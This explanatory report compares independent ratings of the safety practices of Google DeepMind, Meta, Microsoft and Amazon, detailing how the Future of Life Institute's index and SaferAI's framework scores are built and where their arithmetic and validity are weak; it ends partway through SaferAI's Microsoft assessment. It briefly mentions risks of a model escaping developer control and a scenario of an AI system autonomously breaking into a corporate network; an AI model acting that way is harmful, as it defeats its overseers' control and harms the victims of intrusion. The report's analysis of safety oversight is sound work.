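# Independent ratings of the safety practices of Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon

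## What these ratings grade and how one is built

Independent safety ratings compare AI companies by giving each a grade or a number for how it handles the risks of its most capable models. Non-profits, academics and one researcher working alone have published these ratings since 2023. The ratings focus on severe risks, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. The raters have no legal power over the companies and rely mostly on documents the companies publish.

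### The four companies

Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon are frontier developers, companies that build AI models at or near the highest current level of ability. All four corporate groups also have businesses outside AI, and each came to AI in a different way.

Google DeepMind, a laboratory inside Google, builds the Gemini models. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) covers only severe risks and complements Google's general rules for responsible AI. Some scorecards therefore grade the laboratory, while others grade Google.

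Meta became known in AI for letting anyone download the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, of its Llama models. Once weights are public, the developer can't monitor how people use the model or withdraw it, so safeguards that run on the company's servers no longer apply. Meta kept its next family, Muse Spark, closed at first, but published the weights of Muse Spark Open in October 2026. In *Meta releases Muse Spark Open weights, reversing its closed course with conditions*, Chen (2026) treated this as a change of direction.

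Microsoft owns a large part of OpenAI (about 27 percent after OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025) and has built much of its AI business on OpenAI's models. It also develops its own models under the name MAI. Its *Responsible AI Transparency Report* presents two of these, both image generators. Microsoft's safety policy applies to the models it develops itself, and to another company's model only if Microsoft has retrained it using more than a third of the computing power that went into the original. A grade for Microsoft is therefore a poor guide to the safety of everything its customers might use.

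Amazon is in a similar position but has more suppliers. Its cloud service Bedrock rents out models from many developers alongside Amazon's own Nova family. Amazon described itself as "both a developer and deployer of AI" in its submission to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*. In July 2026 Amazon was cutting back several Nova models to focus on a new frontier effort, according to eWEEK's *Amazon Scales Back Nova AI Models as Premier Nears End of Life* (2026). On December 1 Amazon (2026) introduced Ergo, a model for software and office work, and released its weights.

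Amazon, Google and Microsoft offer one of Meta's models for download through their cloud services, according to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026). The scorecards mostly grade companies for the models they build, and much less for other companies' models that they host.

### Safety frameworks and the Seoul commitments

Much of the evidence behind the ratings comes from safety frameworks, the companies' published policies on how they will identify, measure and limit severe risks from their most capable models. These policies center on capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which a company promises stronger safeguards.

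Under Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), for instance, the company first runs its most advanced models through general tests of skills such as reasoning and software engineering. If a model does well enough, Microsoft examines it more closely for particular dangers and rates it low, medium, high or critical on each. For biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, a model is rated high if, for example, it gives meaningful help to someone with a science degree who wants to make a known weapon. Microsoft then adds safeguards and tests again. It promises to release the model only once the rating is down to medium or low, and to pause development and deployment if it cannot lower the rating that far. A promise to pause like this is called a pause commitment.

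The non-profit SaferAI has tried to work out what a good framework should contain by drawing on older industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, expect a company to look for risks, including ones nobody has yet listed, and to work out how each could cause harm. They want it to state how much risk it will accept, as a probability and a severity, and to tie that figure to measurable triggers, so that if a model scores above a set level on a test, its safeguards must reach a specified level. The company should name its safeguards in advance and settle who makes decisions and who checks them.

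Most frameworks exist because of a promise to governments. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, including Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and to set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. The commitments were voluntary and carried no penalty for breaking them.

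METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, had proposed such policies in 2023, before the summit, and Anthropic and OpenAI each published one that year. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety* page dates the lab's first policy to May 17, 2024, a few days before the Seoul meeting. The other three companies followed in February 2025, the month of the Paris deadline. Microsoft traces its framework directly to the Seoul promise, and Amazon does the same in *Independent evaluations demonstrate Nova Premier’s safety*. By December 2025 four more companies had signed the Seoul promise, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve published frameworks. That left eight of the twenty signatories without one, ten months after the deadline.

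Some of what companies promised in Seoul has since become a legal requirement. Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI must give regulators a framework that meets set criteria. California requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and comply with it. Stelling and colleagues put the maximum fine at $1 million per violation but say it is not yet clear exactly what would count as a violation.

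Three of the four companies revised their frameworks in 2026:

- **Google DeepMind** issued version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* on April 17. It added a set of lower warning levels beneath its main capability thresholds.
- **Meta** replaced its *Frontier AI Framework* on April 8 with what Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) called a "more rigorous version". The new title was Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*. By October Meta was referring to a "Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework", so a reader who compares ratings from different months may meet three names.
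- **Microsoft** revised its *Frontier Governance Framework* in February, citing new rules in the EU, California and New York. It now also tracks loss of control and harmful manipulation, although it is still working out how to test for either.
- **Amazon** appears to have left Amazon's *Frontier Model Safety Framework* as it was in February 2025. Krishna, Memelli and colleagues (2026), who work at Amazon, were still using it in January 2026 to test the model Nova 2.0 Lite.

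A scorecard grade from 2025 for Google DeepMind, Meta or Microsoft applies to a text that the company has since replaced.

### Five choices behind every scorecard

Anyone who builds a scorecard has to decide which companies to rate, what evidence to admit, which questions to ask, how to score each answer and how to combine the scores. The SaferAI study by Stelling and colleagues and the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), two of the best-known scorecards, differ on nearly all of these decisions. The institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, has published its index since 2024.

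SaferAI rated all twelve companies that had published a framework. The Future of Life Institute rated nine companies, including three Chinese developers but not Microsoft or Amazon. Raters usually leave a company out because of their selection rule, not as a judgment of the company.

The ratings also use different evidence. SaferAI graded only the text of the frameworks. The Future of Life Institute gathered research papers, test results and model cards (the documents in which developers report a model's abilities, tests and limits), and surveyed the companies. It stopped collecting evidence on June 3, 2026, so neither Muse Spark Open nor Ergo could affect the grades it published that July.

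An indicator is a single question about a company, and a domain is a group of indicators that receives its own grade. The Future of Life Institute uses 37 indicators in six domains, and they cover matters that a safety framework may not address, such as how a company treats whistleblowers. SaferAI asks 65 narrower questions about each safety framework, including whether the company has an executive in charge of risk.

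Raters then turn the answers into marks. SaferAI's staff gave each company a percentage on each question, 780 scores in all, and published their reasons. They checked whether a commitment was present and did not try to judge its quality. The Future of Life Institute gives the evidence to seven outside experts, who award letter grades for whole domains.

The last step is to add up the indicator scores. Each indicator's weight, its share of the total, can decide which company comes first. Suppose a scorecard rates two invented companies, Alder and Birch, from 0 to 100 on two indicators, outside testing of models and protection of whistleblowers. Alder lets outsiders test its models thoroughly but does little to protect whistleblowers, while Birch is respectable on both.

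| | Outside testing | Whistleblower protection | Total, weights 50/50 | Total, weights 75/25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 80 | 30 | 55 | 67.5 |
| Birch | 50 | 70 | 60 | 55 |

With equal weights, Birch wins by five points. If testing counts for three quarters of the total, Alder wins by 12.5, although neither company has changed its practices. If *w* is the weight on testing, Alder's total is 80*w* + 30(1 − *w*) and Birch's is 50*w* + 70(1 − *w*). The totals are equal when *w* is 4/7, or about 57 percent, and Alder leads above that point. The right weight depends on how much one thinks outside testing matters, not on any fact about the companies. If Alder had scored higher on both indicators, it would have led under any weights. A lead is therefore more likely to depend on the weights when rivals have different strengths than when one company is ahead on nearly everything.

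### Whether a score means what it seems to mean

Test designers in psychology and education have long had names for the ways a score can mislead, and three of those names are useful here.

A score has construct validity if it measures the thing it is named after. A driving exam that consists only of questions about road signs lacks it, because people who cannot steer can pass. Safety ratings that rely on written policies raise the same concern, because a company's practices may differ from what it has documented. Stelling and colleagues list this among the limits of their own study.

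A rating has criterion validity if its scores agree with some independent outcome. Restaurant hygiene scores have it, for example, if restaurants with higher scores cause fewer cases of food poisoning. AI scorecards are hard to check this way because the catastrophes they mainly concern have not happened, so a test has to use lesser outcomes, such as smaller incidents or whether companies kept their promises.

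Inter-rater reliability is how closely different graders agree when they judge the same evidence. If two teachers give the same essay a B and a D, their reliability is low, and the student has little reason to trust either grade. High agreement doesn't prove that the grades are valid, since both teachers may be rewarding neat handwriting instead of the quality of the essay.

### Which scorecards rate which companies

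Besides the AI Safety Index and SaferAI's study, four other scorecards cover some or all of these companies. Researchers at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge graded the safety policies that developers submitted to the British government before its 2023 AI summit. A single researcher produced AI Lab Watch. Another group of academics checked how far companies had kept their voluntary 2023 promises to the White House. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which began at Stanford University, scores how much developers disclose about their models, a broader subject than severe risk.

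Google DeepMind (or Google) and Meta appear in all six. Microsoft and Amazon are missing from some, so any comparison of all four companies must use fewer sources.

| Scorecard | Published | Google DeepMind | Meta | Microsoft | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leverhulme Centre's policy ranking | 2023 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Foundation Model Transparency Index | 2023, 2024, 2025 | Yes, as Google | Yes | 2024 only | Yes |
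| AI Lab Watch | 2024–2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| AI Safety Index (Future of Life Institute) | 2024, July 2025, December 2025, July 2026 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| SaferAI's framework scores (Stelling and colleagues) | 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| White House commitments scorecard | 2025 | Yes, as Google | Yes | Yes | Yes |

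## How the AI Safety Index turns evidence into letter grades

The Future of Life Institute has published four editions of its AI Safety Index, the latest in July 2026. In the announcement of the first edition, the institute's president, Max Tegmark, said it would give the public "a clear picture of where these AI labs stand". The institute also wants to influence the companies. It argued in 2025 that competition can push them to put profits ahead of safety, and that regular outside reviews would improve their incentives.

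The 2026 edition gave Google DeepMind a C and Meta a D+. The institute chose the companies and questions and compiled the evidence. Outside experts gave the grades, and the institute averaged them, first within each domain and then across domains.

### How companies get onto the list

The institute looks mainly for companies with the most capable models. For the 2026 edition, it consulted the April 11 leaderboard of Arena, a website where people compare chatbots' answers and vote for the better one. A company that had slipped down the rankings could still qualify if it was investing in new frontier models. The institute also wanted at least one company each from North America, Europe and Asia.

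These criteria leave room for judgment. The Chinese developer DeepSeek had no model in the top ten that April, but the institute kept it for one more edition because of the company's continued investment. The French company Mistral joined the list for the first time and was its only European member.

Microsoft and Amazon have appeared in none of the four editions. The first covered six companies, and the list has grown by one each time. In explaining its selection, the Future of Life Institute gives its reasons for keeping DeepSeek but does not mention Microsoft or Amazon. Perhaps neither had a model of its own close enough to the top of Arena's leaderboard. But Arena ranks models by how much people like their answers, and a model could rank low there and still be good at breaking into computer systems, for example.

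### What the reviewers receive

The 37 indicators are divided very unevenly among six domains. Each domain counts for one sixth of the overall score, so an indicator in a small domain tends to matter more than one in a large domain. The last column of the table shows how much, assuming reviewers weigh all the indicators in a domain equally, which they don't have to do.

| Domain | Indicators | What it covers | Share of total per indicator |
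|---|---|---|---|
| Risk Assessment | 6 | Tests of the company's main current model for dangerous abilities, and outside checks on those tests | 2.8% |
| Current Harms | 9 | Results on standard safety tests, safeguards, privacy, incidents, military use | 1.9% |
| Safety Frameworks | 4 | The quality of the company's published framework | 4.2% |
| Existential Safety | 4 | Plans and research for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities | 4.2% |
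| Governance & Accountability | 4 | Legal structure and protection of whistleblowers | 4.2% |
| Information Sharing | 10 | Disclosure, voluntary commitments, positions on regulation | 1.7% |

The index now has 37 indicators, compared with 42 in the first edition. Of these, 35 come from the December 2025 edition. The two new ones cover major safety incidents and military use, and both are in Current Harms.

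The institute relied mostly on public documents, including company policies and interviews with executives. It preferred companies' own documents to secondhand accounts, but used investigative journalism for practices that companies had not disclosed. It also used material from other raters. SaferAI supplied the indicators and much of the evidence for the Safety Frameworks domain, and AI Lab Watch's list of published safety research informed the Existential Safety domain. Agreement between the Index and either rater's scorecard about a company is therefore weaker confirmation than it looks, because the graders saw some of the same material.

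The institute emailed the companies a survey on April 20 to fill gaps in the public record. The institute says the survey has 35 questions, but the published questionnaire has 34. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and the Chinese developer Z.ai responded, while Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not. Companies could skip any question. Nearly half of the questions concern whistleblowing, and Google DeepMind skipped all of these by answering that nothing had changed since the previous year. The institute published the companies' answers after the grading.

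Some answers were still informative. Google DeepMind disclosed that it pays its outside testers and said the payments do not depend on their conclusions. It also has the final say over what its model cards report about the testers' work. Meta described a whistleblower policy that all its staff can read but outsiders can see only in summary.

The institute arranged all this material in grading sheets, one for each domain. For each indicator, the sheet gives a definition, a reason for including it, any relevant laws and the evidence on each company. One indicator in Information Sharing, for example, is whether a company has published a detailed description of how it wants its models to behave. The sheet summarizes OpenAI's long public description. Its entry for Google DeepMind reads only "No detailed specification available". Meta had none either, but the sheet quotes Meta's promise to publish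 one.

A reviewer reads the evidence on all ten indicators in the domain, decides how much each matters and gives each company a single letter grade. The indicators themselves have no scores at this stage. The sheet describes in words what each letter should mean. In Information Sharing, for example, a company should get a C if it offers "limited or curated" information, cooperates selectively with outsiders and takes mixed or neutral positions on safety regulation.

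### From reviewers' letters to a published score

Six of the seven reviewers work at universities. They include Stuart Russell of Berkeley, who co-wrote the standard textbook on AI, and Robert Trager, who directs an AI governance program at Oxford. The seventh, Sneha Revanur, runs Encode, a youth-led group that campaigns for AI regulation. The institute says it picked people with relevant expertise and no conflicts of interest. Each reviewer graded only the domains in their own field.

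The institute converts letter grades to numbers on the US grade point average scale. An A is worth 4.0, a B 3.0, a C 2.0, a D 1.0 and an F zero. A plus sign adds 0.3 and a minus sign subtracts 0.3. A domain score is the average of the reviewers' grades in that domain, and the overall score is the average of the six domain scores.

Anyone who tries to reproduce Meta's overall score from its six published letters gets the wrong answer:

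| Domain | Meta's letter | Grade points | Domain averages that fit the letter, if rounded down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk Assessment | D+ | 1.3 | 1.3 to just under 1.7 |
| Current Harms | D- | 0.7 | 0.7 to just under 1.0 |
| Safety Frameworks | C- | 1.7 | 1.7 to just under 2.0 |
| Existential Safety | F | 0 | 0 to just under 0.7 |
| Governance & Accountability | D+ | 1.3 | 1.3 to just under 1.7 |
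| Information Sharing | D+ | 1.3 | 1.3 to just under 1.7 |
| **Average** | | **1.05** | **1.05 to just under 1.47** |

The letters average 1.05, but the Future of Life Institute published a score of 1.32, probably because it averages the exact domain scores and rounds each one down only when it prints a letter. If three reviewers gave Meta an F, an F and a D for Existential Safety, the average would be 0.33. That is too low for a D-, so it would appear as an F, but it would still add 0.33 to the sum used to calculate the overall score.

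The institute appears to round scores down when it assigns letters. If it rounded to the nearest letter, Meta's six letters would allow an overall score of at most about 1.26, which is too low to explain the gap. The other eight companies' scores also exceed the averages of their letters, which is consistent with rounding down, as is the institute's description of the numbers on its scale as "grade boundaries".

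The overall letters follow the same rule, and some of the Index's headline findings depend on it. Anthropic came first with 2.66, which is a C+ because a B- starts at 2.7. eWeek put that result in its headline, *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026). If the institute had rounded to the nearest letter, Anthropic would have had a B-. The institute also stressed that three companies had failed, but with nearest-letter rounding xAI (0.65) and DeepSeek (0.47) would have had a D-, and only Mistral (0.33) would have had an F.

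A small drop in score lowered OpenAI's grade between editions. In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute gave it 2.31, just above the 2.3 needed for a C+. In July 2026 it scored 2.28 and dropped to a C. Google DeepMind's score fell by more than twice as much, from 2.08 to 2.01, but its grade stayed the same. The 2026 report gives OpenAI a C in the scorecard but a C+ in the accompanying text.

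Google DeepMind and Meta would have kept their letters under either rule, but Google DeepMind scored only 0.01 above the cutoff for a C, and Meta only 0.02 above the cutoff for a D+. The numerical scores are therefore more useful than the letters for following a company over time, if the reader ignores small changes.

### Whether the reviewers agree

A single reviewer could have changed the letter grade of Google DeepMind or Meta. If all seven reviewers graded a domain and one of them had marked a company a full letter lower, its domain score would have fallen by a seventh of a point and its overall score by about 0.024, enough to lower Google DeepMind to a C- and Meta to a D. Each reviewer had more influence in domains that fewer of them graded, but the institute does not give the number of reviewers for each domain in its account of the grading.

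The Future of Life Institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders cannot measure how closely the reviewers agreed. An average of 2.0 could mean that every reviewer gave a C, or that half gave an A and half gave an F.

The institute acknowledges that panelists' backgrounds "inevitably shape their judgments" and that letting experts choose their own weights makes consistency harder. The written descriptions of each letter grade should bring the reviewers' grades closer together, but they still leave a lot to judgment. In Information Sharing, for example, a company gets a D if it "rarely discloses meaningful information", and reasonable people can differ about what is meaningful.

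The reviewers' published comments show at least one disagreement, over DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, which had disclosed almost nothing about how they treat whistleblowers. Some reviewers found "not much to evaluate", while others pointed out that nobody had reported retaliation at these companies. All three received an F for governance, and readers cannot tell how many reviewers thought that grade too harsh.

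Confidentiality may make it easier for academics to be frank about powerful companies, but the institute could publish the spread of grades in each domain without revealing who gave which grade. Because the grading sheets are public, other researchers could also give them to a second panel and compare the two panels' letter grades.

Without such a check, small changes between editions are hard to interpret. Trager joined the panel in 2026, and both indicators in Current Harms were new that year. OpenAI's drop of 0.03 might be due more to those changes than to anything OpenAI did.

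### Company claims and company silence

The institute has no way to verify most of what companies report. It says it "must assume official reports are truthful" and calls this a significant limitation given the stakes. eWeek cautioned businesses buying AI products that the grades do not certify how safely any particular model performs in use.

The grading sheet given to reviewers can leave out details that a company disclosed in its survey answers. One question asked whether the company's released model was the same version that had gone through its final safety tests. Google DeepMind chose the option that it had modified the model afterward and had described every change in its documentation. In a comment, it added that the model card for Gemini 3.1 Pro had omitted some "very minor fine-tuning changes" (small amounts of extra training), and pointed to a more detailed report on the earlier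 Gemini 3 Pro. The grading sheet includes the option Google DeepMind chose but not its comment.

Another mismatch worked against the company. Google DeepMind told the institute that it had fully implemented its safety framework, but the grading sheet lists implementation as "in progress". The reviewers also received the survey answers, so they could have caught both mismatches.

The Future of Life Institute concedes that it struggles to tell poor transparency from poor practice. For DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral, the grading sheet's entries on tests for biological and chemical dangers read "Not Mentioned", and all three companies received an F for Risk Assessment. They may have run no such tests, or they may have run them and kept the results private. The institute says it chose indicators on which it could find meaningful differences between companies, and it uses the survey to give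 them a chance to disclose what they haven't published.

The Index can reasonably give a low grade to a company that doesn't disclose its safety practices. Outsiders have little reason to trust a company that will not show how it tests its models, and a low grade encourages it to start publishing. But the grade then measures openness as well as safety, so a careful but secretive company could rank below a careless one that publishes a lot. This makes the Index less valid as a measure of safety alone.

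Disclosing more can expose a company to criticism. OpenAI disclosed that some of its outside testers had financial ties to it, and Google DeepMind disclosed its payments to testers. The 2026 report then named both companies when it criticized paid testing. It could fault other companies only for disclosing too little.

The grades do not cover some important practices. Companies rarely reveal how much they spend on protecting their model weights from theft, for instance, so the institute does not grade this spending. Instead it looks at how companies assess the cybersecurity risks of their models.

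### Benchmarks as a stand-in for harm

The institute describes Current Harms as a domain about demonstrated outcomes, but four of its nine indicators are results on benchmarks. These are standard sets of test questions that measure, for example, how often a model refuses a dangerous request or stays honest under pressure. A good result is much weaker evidence about how the product affects its users than about how the model answers those questions, since a chatbot might pass every test and still encourage a vulnerable user's delusions over weeks of conversation.

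The institute largely accepts this point. It quotes one of its own reviewers, who called the domain "not a fully representative assessment of current harm", and says readers should treat benchmark performance as a minimum. The indicator on major incidents, new in 2026, adds more direct evidence, including lawsuits over suicides and self-harm. According to the report, documented harms lowered the grades of companies that had done well on the benchmarks.

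Public incidents are an imperfect measure too. A company with far more users will probably face more lawsuits than an equally careful smaller one, and journalists and courts give more attention to some countries and products than to others. The institute notes that many harms, such as damage to users' ability to think independently, are hard to attribute to any one company.

Mistral objected to the Index on other grounds, telling Axios that its approach penalizes developers who release their model weights (*AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, 2026). Mistral argues that businesses using open models can build in the safety controls they need, and that outside scrutiny of these models is a check on a few companies deciding in private what is safe.

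The complaint has some basis, because one indicator is whether a company stops customers from removing a model's safeguards through further training, and a developer has little power to do that once anyone can download the weights. But this doesn't explain Mistral's last place. Its only grade above an F was a D- for Information Sharing, it had published no safety framework, and the reviewers thought its leaders were dismissive of severe risks. Even a C (2.0) for Current Harms would have raised its overall score to at most 0.67, still an F.

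Krishan (2026), in *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike*, noted that the top four companies in the ranking were all American and had closed models. Tegmark and Sabina Nong, who led the institute's evidence-gathering, warned Krishan against reading too much into that, because xAI, also an American company with closed models, scored almost as badly as DeepSeek, which releases its weights. Tegmark thought the leaders might simply be the richest companies with the most experience, but declined to speculate. Whether open models go with lower scores will matter more for Meta in the next edition, which can take Muse Spark Open into account.

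### A rater that campaigns for regulation

The Future of Life Institute is an advocacy group as well as a rater. In early 2023 it published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in advanced AI research, according to The Decoder's *The AI pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence*. In February 2026 it launched a multimillion-dollar campaign for AI regulation in the United States. Axios noted this history in its coverage of the Index and said the panel consists of researchers and advocates who share serious concerns about advanced AI.

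Two indicators in Information Sharing measure cooperation with the institute's own projects. One records whether a company completed the Index's survey. The other records whether it endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, AI that outperforms all humans at most cognitive tasks. The ban would last until scientists broadly agree that the technology is safe and controllable and the public strongly supports developing it.

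Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) identified the institute as the organizer of that statement, and Hardin (2026), writing on the institute's behalf in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, said that it had launched the initiative. Russell, one of the Index's reviewers, signed the statement. The grading sheet describes the statement as an open letter supported by a broad coalition, and its definition does not mention the institute's role.

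The institute defends the endorsement indicator by arguing that signing publicly commits a company to restraint where the dangers are greatest. The justification for the survey indicator is that a company that responds gives the public information, because the institute publishes the answers. Still, such a company can earn credit twice, for responding and for what it discloses.

Neither indicator seems to have had much effect on the grades. With equal weights inside the domain, the two together make up about 3 percent of the overall score. Z.ai completed the survey and its chief executive signed the statement, but it received a D for Information Sharing, the same grade as Alibaba Cloud and xAI, which did neither. Five Google DeepMind employees signed the statement, but none of its leaders did. The sheet lists no signatories from Meta.

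The institute's policy views influence the grade more through its description of an A in the same domain. To earn one, a company must publicly advocate "stronger safety and accountability standards", including in its dealings with legislators. Google DeepMind opposed California's proposed AI safety law SB 1047 in 2024, arguing that it would burden developers and that state rules can fragment regulation. A reader who agrees would see no reason to mark the company down for it. The institute would reply that lobbying affects the whole industry's safety, whatever a company does with its own models. That position is reasonable, but it is a political judgment, and the grade includes it.

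Nong held a similar view to Krishan, saying that "corporate self-governance is just in itself inadequate". She may well have based this on the evidence she collected, which included several companies backing away from their pause commitments. A company that disagrees might ask how she and her colleagues chose what to put on the sheets.

Giving Existential Safety a sixth of the total probably matters more than any single indicator. The institute acknowledges that leading governance frameworks do not explicitly cover this subject, but says it included the domain because experts consider planning for such risks urgent. Six of the nine companies received an F in this domain, and none scored above a D+.

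Based on the published figures, Google DeepMind would have scored an estimated 2.15 to 2.21 without that domain, still a C, and Meta 1.44 to 1.58, still a D+. Both companies would also keep their letter grades if Information Sharing were left out as well. The institute's choice of domains therefore does little to explain these two companies' grades, though its priorities could still have influenced how strictly the reviewers graded the other four domains.

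## SaferAI's percentage scores for written safety frameworks

The French non-profit SaferAI considers far less evidence than the Future of Life Institute but discloses more about how it scores companies. It marks each company's safety framework against 65 criteria and publishes every mark. In its December 2025 study, Meta scored 21 percent, Google DeepMind 20 percent, and Microsoft and Amazon 18 percent each. Of the twelve companies, Anthropic scored highest with 34 percent, and the Canadian developer Cohere scored lowest with 8 percent.

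### Why SaferAI reads only the framework

SaferAI published its first ratings in October 2024. Its founder, Siméon Campos, wanted to develop a clear standard for how AI companies handle risk, according to Chow's *Some Top AI Labs Have 'Very Weak' Risk Management, Study Finds*. Elon Musk's xAI received the lowest rating.

For that edition, SaferAI considered all of a company's public documents, including model cards and research papers. It has since graded only the framework, because a framework is a formal commitment, while a paper may describe something a company did once. For example, Anthropic described in 2022 how it searched its models for dangers nobody had predicted. If Anthropic's framework does not mention the practice, outsiders can't tell whether it continues.

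SaferAI also worried that counting everything companies publish could unfairly favor the largest ones, since some publish much more than others. It found model cards hard to compare consistently because their level of detail varies so much, even within one company.

The narrower rule may have lowered the score of Google DeepMind, which publishes a lot of safety research. In the second edition, in July 2025, its score fell to 20 percent and OpenAI took second place from it. Campos said Google scored low despite some good safety research because it makes few solid commitments in its policies. Meta scored 22 percent in July and 21 percent in December.

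### What the criteria ask for

The criteria fall into four equally weighted dimensions: risk identification, risk analysis and evaluation (setting an acceptable level of risk and noticing when a model exceeds it), risk treatment (safeguards and continued checks that they work) and risk governance.

Risk analysis and evaluation, the most technical of these, begins with a risk tolerance, which is the most risk a company is willing to accept. SaferAI gives the example of a less than 1 percent chance per year of causing more than $500 million in economic damage. A company can't measure that chance directly before it releases a model, so it needs measurable proxies.

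A key risk indicator is a measurable sign of how dangerous a model is, usually its score on a test of a dangerous skill. A key control indicator is a measurable sign of how well the safeguards work, such as the success rate of attempts to trick the model into giving harmful answers. SaferAI wants companies to link the two in an if-then rule.

For instance, a company might decide that if its model can solve 60 percent of a set of laboratory problems about growing viruses, it must keep the success rate of attempts to get around its safeguards below 1 percent. If the company cannot meet that limit, it holds the model back. It should also explain why these two thresholds would keep the risk within its tolerance.

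The capability thresholds in existing frameworks are the "if" half of if-then rules, and most are vague. For example, companies refer to a model giving "meaningful uplift" to an attacker without saying how much help is meaningful. The "then" half, which covers safeguards, is usually even weaker. None of the twelve companies scored above 10 percent for setting a measurable standard for its safeguards against misuse.

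### How the marks become a percentage

SaferAI scores each criterion at one of seven levels. A company gets 0 percent if its framework does not mention the subject, 10 percent if it only acknowledges it, and 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100 percent as the treatment becomes fuller and more rigorous. A firm promise ("we will") scores higher than a discretionary one ("we may consider"), because one purpose of a framework is to settle in advance what a company will do if a danger appears. On some criteria, a company can make up for weaker commitments by letting outsiders check its work.

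One researcher scored the first three dimensions and another scored governance. Two more then reviewed all the scores to make sure that companies with similar wording had received similar scores. The team revised the scores until few disagreements remained, and published more than 100,000 words explaining them and suggesting improvements.

That record lets a reader challenge any individual mark, which is impossible with the AI Safety Index's confidential grades. But the reviewers worked from the first scorer's marks instead of grading the frameworks afresh, so nobody knows how much two independent scorers would have differed.

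The decision-making criteria, one part of governance, show how the arithmetic works. All four carry equal weight.

| Criterion | Meta | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|
| A named person responsible for each risk | 10% | 0% |
| A risk committee of managers | 25% | 0% |
| Rules for deciding whether to go ahead with a model | 75% | 50% |
| Procedures for escalating incidents | 10% | 0% |
| **Average** | **30%** | **12.5%, published as 13%** |

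Decision-making is a quarter of the governance score, so Meta's 30 percent for decision-making contributes 7.5 points. Advice, audits, board oversight, culture and transparency add about seven more, bringing Meta's governance score to 15 percent. Governance is a quarter of the total score, so it contributes slightly less than 4 of Meta's 21 points.

SaferAI set the weights according to its own view of what matters, and some of them are debatable. Explaining why a framework leaves out certain risks counts for 5 percent of the total, while a policy of halting development when safeguards fall short counts for only 3.25 percent. Many readers would give the halting policy more weight than the explanation.

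### Where each company gained and lost marks

The four companies have similar total scores, but Meta and Google DeepMind scored higher on identifying and analyzing risks, while Microsoft and Amazon scored higher on governance.

| Dimension | Meta | Google DeepMind | Microsoft | Amazon | Median of 12 companies | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | 23% | 22% | 7% | 11% | 16% | 47% |
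| Risk analysis and evaluation | 27% | 21% | 13% | 16% | 17% | 39% |
| Risk treatment | 20% | 27% | 28% | 23% | 21% | 54% |
| Risk governance | 15% | 12% | 25% | 21% | 20% | 75% |
| **Overall** | **21%** | **20%** | **18%** | **18%** | **18%** | **54%** |

**Meta** earned its best marks for describing the disasters it wanted to prevent. Its framework listed outcomes such as widespread economic damage from large-scale fraud, and explained how AI could contribute to each one. In one scenario, an AI system, without human help, breaks into a well-defended corporate network to steal secrets or demand a ransom. Meta scored 41 percent for this kind of risk modeling, more than any other company. It also scored highest for its plans to look for new kinds of risk after a model's release.

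Meta gave much less detail about its safeguards. It received 75 percent for stating how secure its models should be at each level of danger, including a rule that only a small number of experts could use the most dangerous ones. But it received 10 percent for describing the measures that would achieve this security. Meta also promised to reduce the risk from misuse to "moderate levels" without defining the term. It scored zero on board oversight, internal audit and protection for employees who raise concerns.

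**Google DeepMind** was the only company to cover all four main risk areas on SaferAI's list: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and AI that speeds up AI research. It also came first for its key control indicators. For each dangerous capability, it used a scale developed by the research organization RAND to recommend a level of protection against theft, and explained the choice.

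Google DeepMind's framework scored 4 percent on risk tolerance and did not make clear how much risk the company would accept. It described its capability thresholds as marking a "heightened risk of severe harm" but did not define "heightened risk" or "severe harm". Its governance score of 12 percent was the third lowest of the twelve frameworks. It referred to "appropriate corporate governance bodies" without naming them, although an earlier version had named three internal councils.

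SaferAI lowered Google DeepMind's marks for that and other changes when version 3.0 of the framework replaced version 2.0 in September 2025. Version 2.0 had given a doubling of the 2020–2024 pace as an example of AI dangerously accelerating AI research, while version 3.0 referred only to "historical rates". Google DeepMind also went from saying that it would update its safety arguments as it tested its models further to saying that it might. SaferAI accepts that the company may not have changed what it does internally, but argues that outsiders can't tell without a published explanation of each change.

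**Microsoft** tied with Cohere and the South Korean company Naver for the lowest mark on risk identification, 7 percent. It covered few of the main risks, did not justify leaving out the others and published no scenarios of how harm might occur. It did much better on testing. It promised to retest its models at least every six months to account for techniques that make a model more capable after its original training. It also recognized that its testers need to try as hard as a real attacker would to draw out a model's dangerous abilities.

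Microsoft's framework made senior executives responsible for managing risks and let employees report concerns anonymously, with protection from retaliation. It scored 90 percent for explaining its governance structure, more than any other company's. It also had the highest score for internal audit, but only 50 percent, because SaferAI could not tell whether the auditors would examine how well Microsoft handles AI risks or only whether staff had followed procedure.

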